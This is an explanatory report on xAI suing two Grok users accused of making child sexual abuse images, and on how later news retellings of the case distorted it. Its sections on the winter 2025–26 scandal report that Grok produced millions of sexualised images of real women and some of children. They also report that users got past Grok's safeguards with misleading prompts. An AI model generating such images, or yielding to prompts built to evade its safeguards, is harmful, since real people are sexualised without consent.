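# xAI's demand that Grok users pay its legal costs (August 2026)

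## Why was xAI facing lawsuits over Grok's images by the summer of 2026?

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also generates images and video. In July 2026 xAI sued two American men, accusing them of using Grok to make sexual images of children, and asked the courts to make them pay xAI's costs of defending against lawsuits from alleged victims. Those lawsuits arose from events in the winter of 2025–26, when people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual pictures on a scale that led several governments to investigate.

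Child-protection bodies use the term child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, for sexual images of children. It covers recordings of actual abuse as well as pictures of real children altered with software or generated with AI. A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-made sexual image or video of a real person of any age who did not consent to it.

### Grok and its owners

People can use Grok through its own app and website or inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Musk controls all of it, but the corporate ownership has changed. xAI bought X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for the rocket company's first public share sale. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement of the second deal didn't mention Grok, which some countries had recently blocked over sexual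 deepfakes of women.

SpaceX went public in June 2026. On 6 July xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI, though official filings did not yet carry the new name, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Press reports and court papers from that summer therefore use several names for the same business.

### From "Spicy" mode to the January restrictions

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool that makes pictures and short videos from a written prompt, with a "Spicy" setting for nude and suggestive material. At first only some paying subscribers had it. From 7 August anybody could use it free, according to a coalition's letter to regulators published by the Consumer Federation of America (2025). The letter quotes a reviewer who got topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first try, without asking for nudity. *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) describes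 the same problem with other celebrities.

When the coalition tested the tool on 11 August, Grok did not offer "Spicy" for photographs that users uploaded. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that signed the letter, objected that the tool could still generate nude images resembling particular people.

On 29 December, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs. The Independent reported that users had it undress the subjects, or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Users could now target anyone they had a photograph of, not only people famous enough for the model to generate their faces without one. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January the practice had spread "on a mass scale". By then, Grok's account on X had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards".

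xAI tightened access in two steps. On 9 January (some reports say the 8th) it limited the editing feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions against undressing people. Satter, Wang and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, give the company's own description: it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people, and it stopped users from generating such content in places where the law forbids it. The second half of that is narrower than it sounds, since it leaves the answer to local law.

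After the first step, people without a subscription could still edit images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). After the second, the standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

X also held users responsible for the images they asked Grok to make. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot (2026) said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's July suits against users start from the same premise.

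### How many images?

Most accounts, and the victims' own court papers, use a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Its researchers used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 (65%) were sexualised, and 101 were sexualised images that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, those counts become about 3,003,000 and 23,300.

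If the pictures were sorted correctly, chance alone would put the extrapolated total of three million off by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 pictures, and the same calculation gives a range of very roughly 19,000 to 28,000. A bigger sample would narrow that range but wouldn't correct mistakes in the sorting. Twenty pictures wrongly judged to show a child would add more than 4,600 to the total.

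The 23,000 figure is also not a count of illegal images, because "sexualised" is not a legal category and the researchers could judge age only by appearance. Nor is it a count of victims, since one person can appear in thousands of pictures. The estimate covers only images on X, so it leaves out those made in the standalone app or in other companies' apps that run on xAI's technology.

Musk replied at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That does not fully address the estimate, because an image can be sexualised without nudity. Reuters said the images showed women and sometimes minors in revealing bikinis or underwear, or in degrading poses.

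Two other groups made their own counts. The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to search 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. The paper put the total at 1.8 million sexualised images over nine days, which is lower than CCDH's total but covers only women and a shorter period.

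AI Forensics, a European research group, collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, a period that began before the editing feature launched. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) explains that the group used Google's Gemini vision model to identify people who looked 18 or younger, who appeared in 2% of the images. That is about four times CCDH's share for children, but the two figures are not comparable because the 2% includes non-sexualised images and people who looked 18.

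The broad findings are well supported. In two separate samples, more than half of the images Grok produced showed people sexualised or barely dressed, and the total on X ran into the millions. The figure of 23,000 is a rough estimate, and the true number is probably in the tens of thousands.

### The victims' lawsuits

An anonymous plaintiff brought the first suit listed in SpaceX's prospectus in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 23 January 2026. It was a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position if the judge agrees.

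Three Tennessee teenagers filed the second, in the same court, on 16 March. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say that a man, since arrested, used real photographs of the girls, some from social media, to make sexual images and videos with xAI's technology through an app on his phone. He then allegedly traded them on Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega for sexual material showing other minors. The teenagers want to represent everyone in the United States whose real childhood images Grok sexualised. Their lawyers say that class numbers in the thousands.

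The suit rests on two federal statutes and on California law. Masha's Law lets people who suffered sexual exploitation as minors, including through CSAM, sue for damages. The Trafficking Victims Protection Act allows claims against those who knowingly profit from a trafficking venture. The state-law claims include negligence and defective design. The plaintiffs say xAI left out the CSAM safeguards that every other major AI company uses, gave the model standing instructions to presume good intent, and sold "Spicy" mode as a premium benefit after the scandal broke. They want compensation, punitive damages and a court order requiring changes.

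Nearly all of the lawsuit concerns how xAI designed and sold the product, rather than the conduct of the man who made the pictures.

On 14 July the plaintiffs amended the complaint. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), a report by NPR, describes the changes. Two women joined, one from Wyoming and one from Wisconsin, bringing the number of anonymous plaintiffs to five. The plaintiffs also added a second defendant, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in connection with the Tennessee claims. They now allege that the app on the man's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". xAI remains a defendant, so the plaintiffs will have to show which company's model produced which pictures. xAI also has a problem, because somebody who used another firm's app may never have agreed to xAI's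 terms.

According to the Wyoming plaintiff's complaint, her stepfather used Grok itself to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph, taken when she was about 11. He died two days after investigators searched his devices and charged him.

Her claim also covers what xAI told the authorities, which was not the focus of the March complaint. US law requires internet companies to report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house for such reports. The complaint says that xAI sent one tip about her, in February, and that it included none of the images. The company allegedly withheld the man's IP address, which could have helped to identify him, even after officials asked for it several times. xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment. NCMEC wrote in March that many companies send it tips without enough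 information to act on, because the law does not require more.

In addition to the suits by victims, the city of Baltimore brought a case on 24 March under its consumer protection ordinances, asking for penalties and a court order. Families in Arkansas and the writer Ashley St. Clair also filed suits. Satter and colleagues reported that authorities in several places, including California, Canada, Britain and Brazil, had opened investigations. SpaceX told investors in June that it and its subsidiaries would defend themselves "vigorously" in the January, March and Baltimore cases.

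### The $350 million reserve

As a listed company, SpaceX has to tell shareholders about serious legal trouble. In its first quarterly report, on 4 August 2026, it disclosed that it had set aside $354 million for litigation losses "that are probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Under accounting rules, a company books a loss in advance when it thinks it will probably have to pay and can reasonably estimate how much.

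The $354 million in probable losses covers more than the lawsuits over Grok's images. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, lists content-moderation disputes in Europe and the United States, privacy litigation in California and patent cases in Texas alongside the deepfake suits. Some of the unrelated items are large. According to the June prospectus, a Texas jury awarded $105 million against Twitter for infringing a video patent, and the judge added $67 million in interest. That result is under appeal. The prospectus also reports that the European Commission fined X, xAI and Musk €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act.

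SpaceX had $530 million set aside at 31 December 2025, more than three weeks before the first Grok suit on its list. The reserve then shrank by a third as those suits accumulated. For matters outside the reserve, SpaceX says only in its prospectus that it cannot yet estimate the possible loss. How much of the reserve, if any, relates to Grok's images is not public. An accrual for losses also differs from defence costs, which are what xAI spends on lawyers and litigation when others sue it.

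### Terms of service and indemnities

xAI wants to pass those defence costs on to users through a contract, its terms of service. These are the conditions a person accepts by using an online product. The company writes them, and users cannot negotiate them. Few people read them, but a court can still treat them as binding.

An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses, usually from a lawsuit by a third party. Businesses often exchange such promises, and SpaceX's prospectus says the company may give them to customers, suppliers and its own directors, among others. Under Grok's terms of service, by contrast, the user promises to cover xAI's losses and legal expenses from certain claims.

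## What did Politico report in August 2026, and what changed in the retelling?

In late August 2026, Politico reported on xAI's two suits against Grok users, under the title *Musk's AI company sues its users as victim lawsuits over Grok deepfakes mount*. Russian and Greek news sites ran the story on 28 August, some so loosely worded that a reader could think xAI was asking Grok users in general to pay its legal costs.

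### Politico's account

Prime (ПРАЙМ), a Russian business news agency, credited Politico by name and quoted a translated passage in *xAI требует от пользователей Grok оплатить судебные расходы, пишет Politico* (2026), which means "xAI demands that Grok users pay court costs, Politico writes". In Greece, Skai.gr's *Η xAI του Μασκ μηνύει τους χρήστες του Grok* (2026) followed Politico's headline almost word for word and covered the court papers in more detail.

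The two versions agree on the main points. xAI sued two Grok users, claiming that they broke its terms of service by using Grok to make sexual images of children. It wants the courts to hold them responsible for "all reasonable" costs of defending itself against their alleged victims, and for damage to its reputation. Politico called the strategy unusual and aggressive, in Prime's translation, and said companies very rarely sue users for breaking terms of service, even when the user is accused of a crime.

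One defendant is Russell Bloodworth, an Arkansas photographer whom xAI sued in late July. He is accused of using Grok to turn photographs he had taken of children into CSAM, and he has pleaded not guilty. About two weeks earlier, xAI had sued Terry Wayne Harwood of South Carolina, who faces charges of sexual exploitation of a minor.

Both retellings put the number of charges against Bloodworth at more than 100. OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, gives the number as "over 200". Both figures could be correct, but the lower one is safer because the OECD labels its summary as AI-generated.

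Prime quoted no xAI spokesperson and took the company's position from its complaints. According to Skai.gr, xAI argues in those complaints that Grok is a "neutral" tool whose output depends on what the user asks for, and that these users deliberately tried to get round its safeguards.

Skai.gr also reported that alleged victims of Bloodworth had already sued xAI, and that xAI wants a ruling requiring him to cover its legal costs in those cases. Such a ruling would make him responsible for the costs before the total is known, since the total would depend on how many people sue and how long their cases last.

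### The retellings of 28 August

Greece and Moscow keep the same time in summer, so the articles' time stamps can be compared directly. Topontiki.gr published the earliest of the five retellings, *Ο Μασκ και η xAI κάνει μήνυση σε χρήστες του Grok* (2026), at 14:01. The article credited no source, and its full headline ended by criticizing xAI for allowing the deepfakes it was suing over. It named only Harwood, describing him as "among" the users sued, which suggests that there were more than two.

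Topontiki.gr added its own short commentary on the legal meaning of the suits. It suggested that xAI could use them as a defence against the victims, by arguing that a user who broke the rules had asked for the illegal material. The courts would still have to examine whether xAI knew of the risks and took adequate precautions, the site said. It cited no lawyer or ruling, so the commentary is a journalist's analysis rather than a report of a court decision.

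Madata.GR published *Η xAI του Έλον Μασκ μηνύει χρήστες του Grok για deepfakes* (2026) thirty-eight minutes later, crediting topontiki.gr and rearranging its material under new subheadings. The article added no new facts and dropped a qualifier. Topontiki.gr had written early on that xAI was going to court against "certain users", but Madata.GR wrote "the users themselves".

Prime followed at 15:06 and Skai.gr at 19:12. Late that evening, LiFO's *Η xAI του Μασκ μηνύει δικούς της χρήστες* (2026) gave the correct number of users in its summary but described the money broadly, as the costs of court cases brought against the company.

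| Time on 28 August | Outlet | Whom xAI had sued | What xAI wanted paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01 | topontiki.gr | "Certain users", with Harwood named | Costs of its own legal defence |
| 14:39 | Madata.GR | "Users", with Harwood named | Costs of its own legal defence |
| 15:06 | Prime | Two users, both named | "All reasonable" costs of defending against alleged victims' claims, and reputational harm |
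| 19:12 | Skai.gr | Two users | The same, for claims by the two men's own alleged victims |
| 23:34 | LiFO | Two users | Costs of court cases against xAI |

Greek readers could have been further confused by a lawsuit against Musk's company, which HuffPost Greece had covered the previous evening. *Γυναίκα μήνυσε την εταιρεία AI του Μασκ για χρήση υλικού παιδικής πορνογραφίας* (Ζώταλη, 2026) reported that a woman was suing the company over child sexual abuse material that depicted her.

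### Two accused men, not Grok's users at large

Politico's own headline used the vague plural before the Greek and Russian sites did, with xAI suing "its users". In July, when xAI had sued only Harwood, The A.V. Club ran the headline *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM*, although the article's text has "a user".

Translation made some headlines even broader. Madata.GR left out the Greek definite article, so its headline means that xAI is suing some Grok users. Skai.gr included the article, so its headline can be read as referring to Grok users as a whole. Russian has no articles, so Prime's headline can be read either way. Skai.gr and Prime nonetheless had the most exact texts of the five.

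The word "deepfakes" also makes the story sound broader than what Politico reported. Most of the public argument in January was about deepfakes of adult women, whereas the two suits that Politico described concern images of children. Someone who used Grok to put an adult acquaintance in a bikini may have broken a law or a contract, but the August reports give no evidence that xAI was suing over images of adults.

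All four Greek headlines about the user suits could also mislead readers, because they call xAI's action a *mínysi* or use the related verb. In strict legal usage, a *mínysi* is a criminal complaint, although journalists often use the word for any lawsuit. xAI brought civil claims, and the bodies of the Greek articles mostly use the correct term, *agogí*. Both men also face criminal charges in separate proceedings.

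### Defence costs, not court fees

Prime's headline also misleads about the money. It uses *sudebnye raskhody*, a civil procedure term for the court fee and the parties' expenses in the case being heard. In Russia the loser normally has to reimburse the winner for these, so a Russian reader would think xAI had asked for what any successful claimant gets. Prime's first sentence corrects this by specifying the costs of defending against claims by alleged victims.

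In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers, win or lose, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. The winner of a federal case can recover "costs", but these cover only a short list of items such as the clerk's fees, transcripts and witness fees. The fee for filing a civil case is a few hundred dollars. If xAI had asked Harwood and Bloodworth only for court costs, the request would have been routine and unlikely to make the news.

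When xAI sues a user, it pays a filing fee and the lawyers who handle that suit. When a victim sues xAI, the company also has to pay lawyers to answer the complaint, hand over documents, question witnesses and perhaps go to trial. xAI wants the user to pay these defence costs, even though they arise in a separate case to which the user may not be a party. The ordinary rules on costs don't entitle xAI to recover them from the user, so it relies on the indemnity clause in its terms of service.

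The demand is narrower than LiFO's summary implies. According to Skai.gr, it concerns lawsuits by the two men's own alleged victims, including possible future suits. xAI's total bill for Grok litigation is larger, because it includes cases such as Baltimore's consumer-protection suit over how xAI does business. Nothing in the August reports suggests that xAI wants either man to pay for that case.

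Prime and Skai.gr both list reputational harm as if it were one of the defence costs, but a company can suffer it without hiring a lawyer. It is also harder to measure than legal fees, which can be added up from invoices. xAI would have to prove that the damage to its reputation came from these two men and not from the millions of sexualised images that Grok had already posted on X.

### X's terms or xAI's?

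According to Prime and Skai.gr, the two men broke X's terms, not xAI's. This wording probably comes from Politico, because Prime includes it in a passage quoted from the newspaper, and Skai.gr, which did not get it from topontiki.gr, uses it too.

Earlier reports point to xAI's own contract. A Reuters story of 15 July, published by Geo News as *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026), said Harwood was accused of violating the "company's terms of service", meaning xAI's. The OECD entry on Bloodworth also refers to xAI's terms.

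Politico may have used X as shorthand, since many people know Grok as a feature of the network. Prime went further and described X as the place where Grok is hosted, which leaves out the separate app and website. The slip would be harmless for most readers, but it matters in a dispute over who pays, because xAI can hold users only to promises in a contract that they accepted and that xAI has the right to enforce.

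### The order of events

Both suits and the demand for defence costs date from July. A week after the first suit, and more than five weeks before the headlines of 28 August, Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explained that xAI was relying on the indemnity clause to make Harwood pay for lawsuits brought by his alleged victims. Politico's article presented the two suits together, which made them look like a practice rather than one odd lawsuit.

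- **14 July:** xAI sues Harwood in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, according to Deepfake Watch, a publication of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. On the same day, the plaintiffs in the California class action add two women to their case against xAI.
- **15–16 July:** Reuters reports the suit. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, covers it for The Next Web as the first of its kind.
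- **21 July:** Techdirt describes the demand that Harwood cover xAI's costs.
- **23 July:** Potts Law Firm (2026) announces that it has sued xAI for a family whose child allegedly appears in AI-generated CSAM. The firm links the case to the criminal investigation of a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas.
- **Late July:** xAI sues Bloodworth.
- **21–24 August:** The second suit is in the news. The OECD's monitor lists it on the 21st, and on the 24th gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026) presents it as a case against "one of its own users".
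- **28 August:** Prime summarises Politico's report on both suits, and the four Greek sites publish their versions. The photographer's case is still circulating by itself as well, for example in Schonauer (2026), in *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*, a digest for professional photographers.

What xAI did in July can fairly be called an escalation. On 3 January, as The A.V. Club recalled, Musk had warned in a post that users would answer for illegal content they made with Grok. Six months later xAI sued one user and asked that he pay for its defence against others, and about two weeks after that it did the same to a second man. The events that Politico and its retellers described in August were not a further escalation, because xAI took no new step in them and was still suing the same two men.

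## What did xAI allege against the two users, and what did it ask for?

Much more is public about xAI's suit against Terry Wayne Harwood, 67, than about its suit against Russell Bloodworth, because reporters quoted the Harwood complaint at length.

### The allegations against Harwood

The 12-page complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January warning to people who make illegal content with Grok, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). xAI alleges that Harwood opened accounts under false identities, uploaded non-sexual photographs of numerous adults and minors, and had Grok alter the photographs or make new images and videos to depict those people sexually. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports that the alleged activity involved two accounts and ran from 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026.

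The August coverage focused on images of children, but xAI also accuses Harwood of making sexual images of adults without their consent (Brittain, 2026, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, Reuters).

The alleged misuse began three weeks before X launched the photo-editing feature that set off the January scandal, and ended five weeks after xAI added technical restrictions against undressing people. Engadget wrote that Harwood kept generating sexualised edits after xAI introduced those restrictions. If that is right, xAI's own complaint is evidence that the restrictions did not stop a determined user.

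xAI's answer is that the safeguards worked much of the time. It says that Grok refused Harwood's requests on "numerous occasions" and that he kept trying. In Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, a CNN report, the company describes his prompts as "misleading" and designed to get past "built-in safeguards". As Stanciuc points out, xAI does not argue that Grok is incapable of producing this material. It argues that a user defeated the protections, which moves the blame from the product to him.

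How often he allegedly succeeded is unclear, because Reuters, CNN and Engadget give no number of images.

xAI is suing Harwood for breaking the contract that came with a product it offered to the public. As far as the reports show, he was an account holder, and nobody has accused him of hacking. Tech Brew compared the case with one that Microsoft brought in 2024, but that suit was against a group that had allegedly stolen access keys and broken into an image generator sold through Microsoft's cloud service.

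### The criminal charges in South Carolina

Police arrested Harwood in February, five months before xAI sued him. South Carolina's attorney general announced the arrest on 9 March as part of the work of the state's Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force. Harwood faces eight counts of sexual exploitation of a minor, three in the second degree and five in the third.

In South Carolina, the third-degree offence is possessing the material, and the second-degree offence covers acts such as copying, receiving or distributing it. Engadget states as fact that Harwood distributed CSAM, but there is no report of a court finding that he did.

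CNN reported that police arrested him "along with three other men". Officials often announce unrelated arrests in one statement, so this doesn't mean police accused the four of acting together.

It is also uncertain whether all eight counts concern Grok. Techdirt cites the attorney general's announcement as an example of arrests for using Grok to make CSAM, some of which followed reports from X. But the coverage of xAI's suit does not match individual counts to individual images or establish that a report from xAI led police to Harwood.

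### The rules he allegedly broke

Passages of the Harwood complaint quoted by Techdirt show that, in his case, xAI relies on its own Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy. Accounts based on Politico's report said instead that the two men had broken X's terms.

xAI cites four prohibitions. Users may not violate a person's privacy or right of publicity, which is the right to control how others exploit one's name and likeness. They may not undress real people or otherwise place them in a sexual context, and they may not depict anyone's likeness pornographically. The last rule forbids sexualising or exploiting children.

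xAI uses these to allege two main breaches: that Harwood made sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and that he made CSAM. The accusation about consent does not depend on anyone's age or on whether making the images was a crime. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, objected that nothing in this reasoning limits such lawsuits to people who have broken the law, so xAI could use the same argument against a user who had broken any of its rules.

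The civil case is also easier to prove, because xAI only has to show that a breach is more likely than not, while South Carolina's prosecutors must prove their charges beyond reasonable doubt. xAI could win even if a jury acquitted Harwood. A conviction would help the company but might not be enough on its own, because it might rest on images that he didn't make with Grok.

### What xAI wants from Harwood

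xAI is asking for damages, a permanent ban and a declaration that Harwood violated the terms of service (Quartz, 2026). It also wants him to pay its defence costs.

xAI has not put a figure on the damages. A federal court can normally hear a dispute that is purely about a contract only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. If contract is the sole basis of the suit, xAI must be valuing its claims above that sum. The harm it names is "significant legal risk and reputational damage". The company also writes of "profound and lasting harm" to the people in the pictures, but any damages would go to xAI and not to them.

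A declaration is a court's formal ruling on the parties' rights. It does not order anyone to pay, but if xAI won one, it could later bill Harwood for its legal costs without having to prove again that he broke the contract.

The court order would bar Harwood from creating an xAI account and from using Grok, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). xAI can close an account without asking a judge, but that does little to stop a person who signs up again under another name, as xAI says Harwood did. If he ignored a court order, a judge could hold him in contempt and fine or jail him.

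xAI's most open-ended request is for defence costs. In the wording PetaPixel quotes, xAI asks for its reasonable expenses in "any legal action filed by a victim of Defendant's conduct". This wording doesn't limit the number of lawsuits or when they might be filed, and it doesn't exclude cases that xAI loses. Read literally, it would require Harwood to pay xAI's lawyers even if a jury found xAI at fault.

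The request is also limited to the cost of defending a lawsuit and does not cover compensation xAI might have to pay a victim. The indemnity clause xAI relies on is broader and includes damages and liabilities, so the company could try to recover these amounts under its general claim for damages or in a later suit.

There may have been nothing to pay when xAI filed. A week later, Masnick had found no indication that any of Harwood's alleged victims had taken legal action against xAI. He thought it "a little unclear" what the company hoped to gain from the indemnity, other than being seen to take a stand.

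### xAI's figures on its own enforcement

The Harwood complaint also contains the first numbers xAI published on how it polices Grok. xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, "resulting in (at least) 244 arrests". It presents lawsuits against users as a further enforcement step, to be taken "when necessary".

The figures run from 1 January to some point before 14 July, so xAI was sending NCMEC an average of at least 377 reports a day. There was about one known arrest for every 300 reports. This ratio doesn't measure how many reports were useful, because several reports can concern one person, investigations take months, and xAI will not hear of every arrest.

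The figures also don't measure how much CSAM Grok produced, because in the passage that Techdirt and Reuters quote, xAI does not separate images that Grok generated from requests that it blocked or from illegal photographs that users uploaded. The filter would seem to be working if the fifty thousand were all blocked requests, but would seem hardly to exist if they were all finished images. Stanciuc reads the number of reports as evidence both that the filter works and of how much abuse it has to deal with, which seems fair.

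The numbers also come only from xAI, in a lawsuit it brought. They don't measure the quality of the reports. A tip as incomplete as the one the Wyoming woman in the California class action describes would still count as one of the 73,604.

Two lawsuits is very few compared with at least 244 arrests. The coverage does not explain how xAI picked Harwood. He had no connection to the plaintiffs then known to be suing the company, and nothing quoted from the complaint suggests he was among its heaviest users.

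### The criminal case against Bloodworth

Bloodworth, who was 43 when he was arrested, photographed families and children in and around Bentonville. On 8 June 2026 the local police received an online tip that someone was generating CSAM with Grok. They linked the account to him, searched his home on 10 June and arrested him the same day, according to ThreatCluster's *Photographer Arrested for Generating CSAM Using AI*, an automated summary of local news reports.

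Tips of this kind usually reach the police through NCMEC. xAI is an obvious possible source for one about Grok, but none of the accounts of the arrest identifies the sender. If xAI did report him, that would support its claim to be cooperating with the authorities, but it would also raise the question of how much Grok had generated before the report.

Police reportedly found about 1,700 images and videos of child sexual abuse on his phone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, says he allegedly used photographs of clients as reference images for Grok. It cites one family's complaint in dating the incident to 22 April 2026, more than three months after xAI's January restrictions.

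Grok may not have been used on all 1,700 files. ThreatCluster's *Photographer Charged with Creating Deepfake Child Porn in Arkansas* (2026) says "many" of them appeared to be altered with it. In a July announcement, a law firm referred to "thousands" of AI-generated images, which goes further than the police count that other accounts repeat.

Police arrested Bloodworth on 10 June on 100 counts of possessing CSAM and one count of possessing a controlled substance. By 22 July, two days after he appeared in court to enter a plea, local media were reporting more than 200 counts, including unlawful creation of deepfake images under a new Arkansas law.

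"More than 100" fits the time of the arrest, and "more than 200" fits the case from late July on. Politico's lower number was probably the June figure, and the OECD's "over 200" was more current. The OECD summary and both ThreatCluster summaries are machine-written and may all draw on the same few local stories, so the exact number is less certain than the increase.

The most likely reason for the increase is that prosecutors added charges for making the images to those for possessing them. The number of counts also doesn't measure the number of pictures or victims, because prosecutors can base one charge on a single file and leave out hundreds of others.

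Bloodworth pleaded not guilty on 20 July. He was held in the county jail after his arrest but was free on bond under strict conditions by the time of the July reports.

### The Arkansas families' lawsuits

Families began preparing claims against xAI before the company sued Bloodworth. On 16 July Potts Law Firm (2026) announced that it was investigating possible claims and already represented one family. It invited anyone whose child the business had photographed to get in touch, potentially a large group because Bloodworth's work had included local schools and churches.

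A week later, on 23 July, Potts Law Firm announced its first lawsuit. An anonymous child, acting through her parents, is suing two xAI companies and X Corp. in the federal court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, in Little Rock (case number 4:26-CV-750). The family says that somebody generated sexually explicit images of the girl from real photographs of her, with the help of xAI's technology. It wants damages for emotional distress and violation of privacy, among other harms. In its announcement, the firm singles out Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which it says work without safety filters.

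The firm announced a second suit, for another family, on 30 July and said more would follow within days. It must have filed a third in the next two weeks, because on 14 August Potts Law Firm (2026) announced its fourth, the first on behalf of a boy. That case (5:26-cv-5204) is in a different federal court, the Western District of Arkansas.

The August announcement does not mention Bloodworth or his business. It says that the suit follows the firm's earlier ones and that other families are coming forward. That makes a connection plausible, but counting this suit among those for which xAI could bill him would be a guess. The evidence of a link is stronger for the 23 July suit, which the firm itself tied to the criminal investigation of the Bentonville photographer.

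In the two cases whose full titles the firm published, the families sued only xAI's companies and X Corp., not Bloodworth. Plaintiffs often do this when an individual may have little money and a company has a great deal. It also fits the account of Derek Potts, the firm's managing partner, who said the focus of its cases was on "the conduct and actions of the companies" behind the technology.

### xAI's claims against Bloodworth

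xAI sued Bloodworth in late July, shortly after the first family's suit became public. Like Harwood, he is accused of violating xAI's terms of service. According to gen-ai.news, the company argues that he bears full legal responsibility for whatever he prompted Grok to make.

The Greek and Russian accounts of Politico's article report that xAI demanded defence costs and compensation for reputational harm, but they do not name the court or give the exact date. They also do not mention xAI asking for a ban or a declaration that the user broke the terms, although both would be natural requests if xAI used the Harwood complaint as a model.

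| | Harwood | Bloodworth |
|---|---|---|
| Date of xAI's suit | 14 July 2026 | Late July 2026 |
| Court | Northern District of Texas | Not reported |
| People in the images | Adults and children | Children he had photographed |
| Contract | xAI's Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy | xAI's terms of service |
| Defence costs | In any suit by a victim of his conduct | In suits by his alleged victims, including existing ones |
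| Other requests | Damages, a declaration of breach, a permanent ban | Payment for reputational harm; others not reported |
| Known suits against xAI by his alleged victims at the time | None | At least one |

As a portrait photographer, Bloodworth has clients who know that he took pictures of their children, and they can go to the police or a lawyer as soon as they read about an arrest. ThreatCluster reports that families were doing so. Someone whose photograph a stranger copied from the internet may never learn of it. So for the same number of images, xAI could expect Bloodworth's alleged conduct to lead to more lawsuits than Harwood's, and a larger legal bill.

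### Why an existing lawsuit makes the demand more concrete

In Harwood's case, xAI is asking the court to decide who would pay for lawsuits that might never be filed, since nobody was known to have sued the company over his alleged images. Federal judges may rule only on actual disputes, and they often decline to decide indemnity questions that depend on events that haven't happened. A judge could find that Harwood broke the contract, ban him from Grok and still call the request for defence costs premature.

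The suit of 23 July removes much of that uncertainty for Bloodworth. xAI has to respond, and its lawyers start charging as soon as they read the complaint. The company can then show a judge what it has spent, and the judge can examine whether the hours and rates were "reasonable", which requires invoices.

An actual complaint also shows what the family blames xAI for, which could hurt the company. Legal work on whether Bloodworth made a particular image is clearly connected to what he did. That connection is harder to establish for work on whether xAI should have built better filters, because the evidence concerns xAI's own decisions and would be much the same whichever user was involved. If xAI uses the same experts and documents to defend several Arkansas suits and the California class action, somebody will have to decide what share of the bill is Bloodworth's. That problem is still hypothetical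 for Harwood.

xAI could have tried to add him to the family's suit in Little Rock, because federal rules let a defendant bring in someone it believes must reimburse it. Politico and the trade press instead describe a separate lawsuit. In a separate suit, xAI is the plaintiff and can describe the misuse without the child's lawyers present, but it also has to pay for another case.

If the indemnity clause is valid, Bloodworth's case is therefore more likely than the other user's to result in a payment, though this doesn't settle whether he has to pay.

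### Where the cases stood in December 2026

By early December the press had not reported a ruling in either of xAI's suits, or that Harwood or Bloodworth had received the court papers, filed an answer, obtained a pause or lost by default. The last published information about Harwood's position is from July, when Stanciuc wrote that Harwood had not publicly responded to the civil complaint. Techdirt reported that the case had gone to Judge Reed O'Connor in Wichita Falls.

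The lack of news coverage is weak evidence that nothing has happened in the cases, because journalists rarely cover routine filings. The federal rules give a plaintiff 90 days to deliver the complaint to the defendant, who then normally has 21 days to answer, or about 60 if he agrees to accept the papers without formal delivery. The 90 days ran out in mid-October for the Harwood suit and in late October for the Bloodworth suit. Something should therefore have happened in both cases by December, even if only a judge granting more time.

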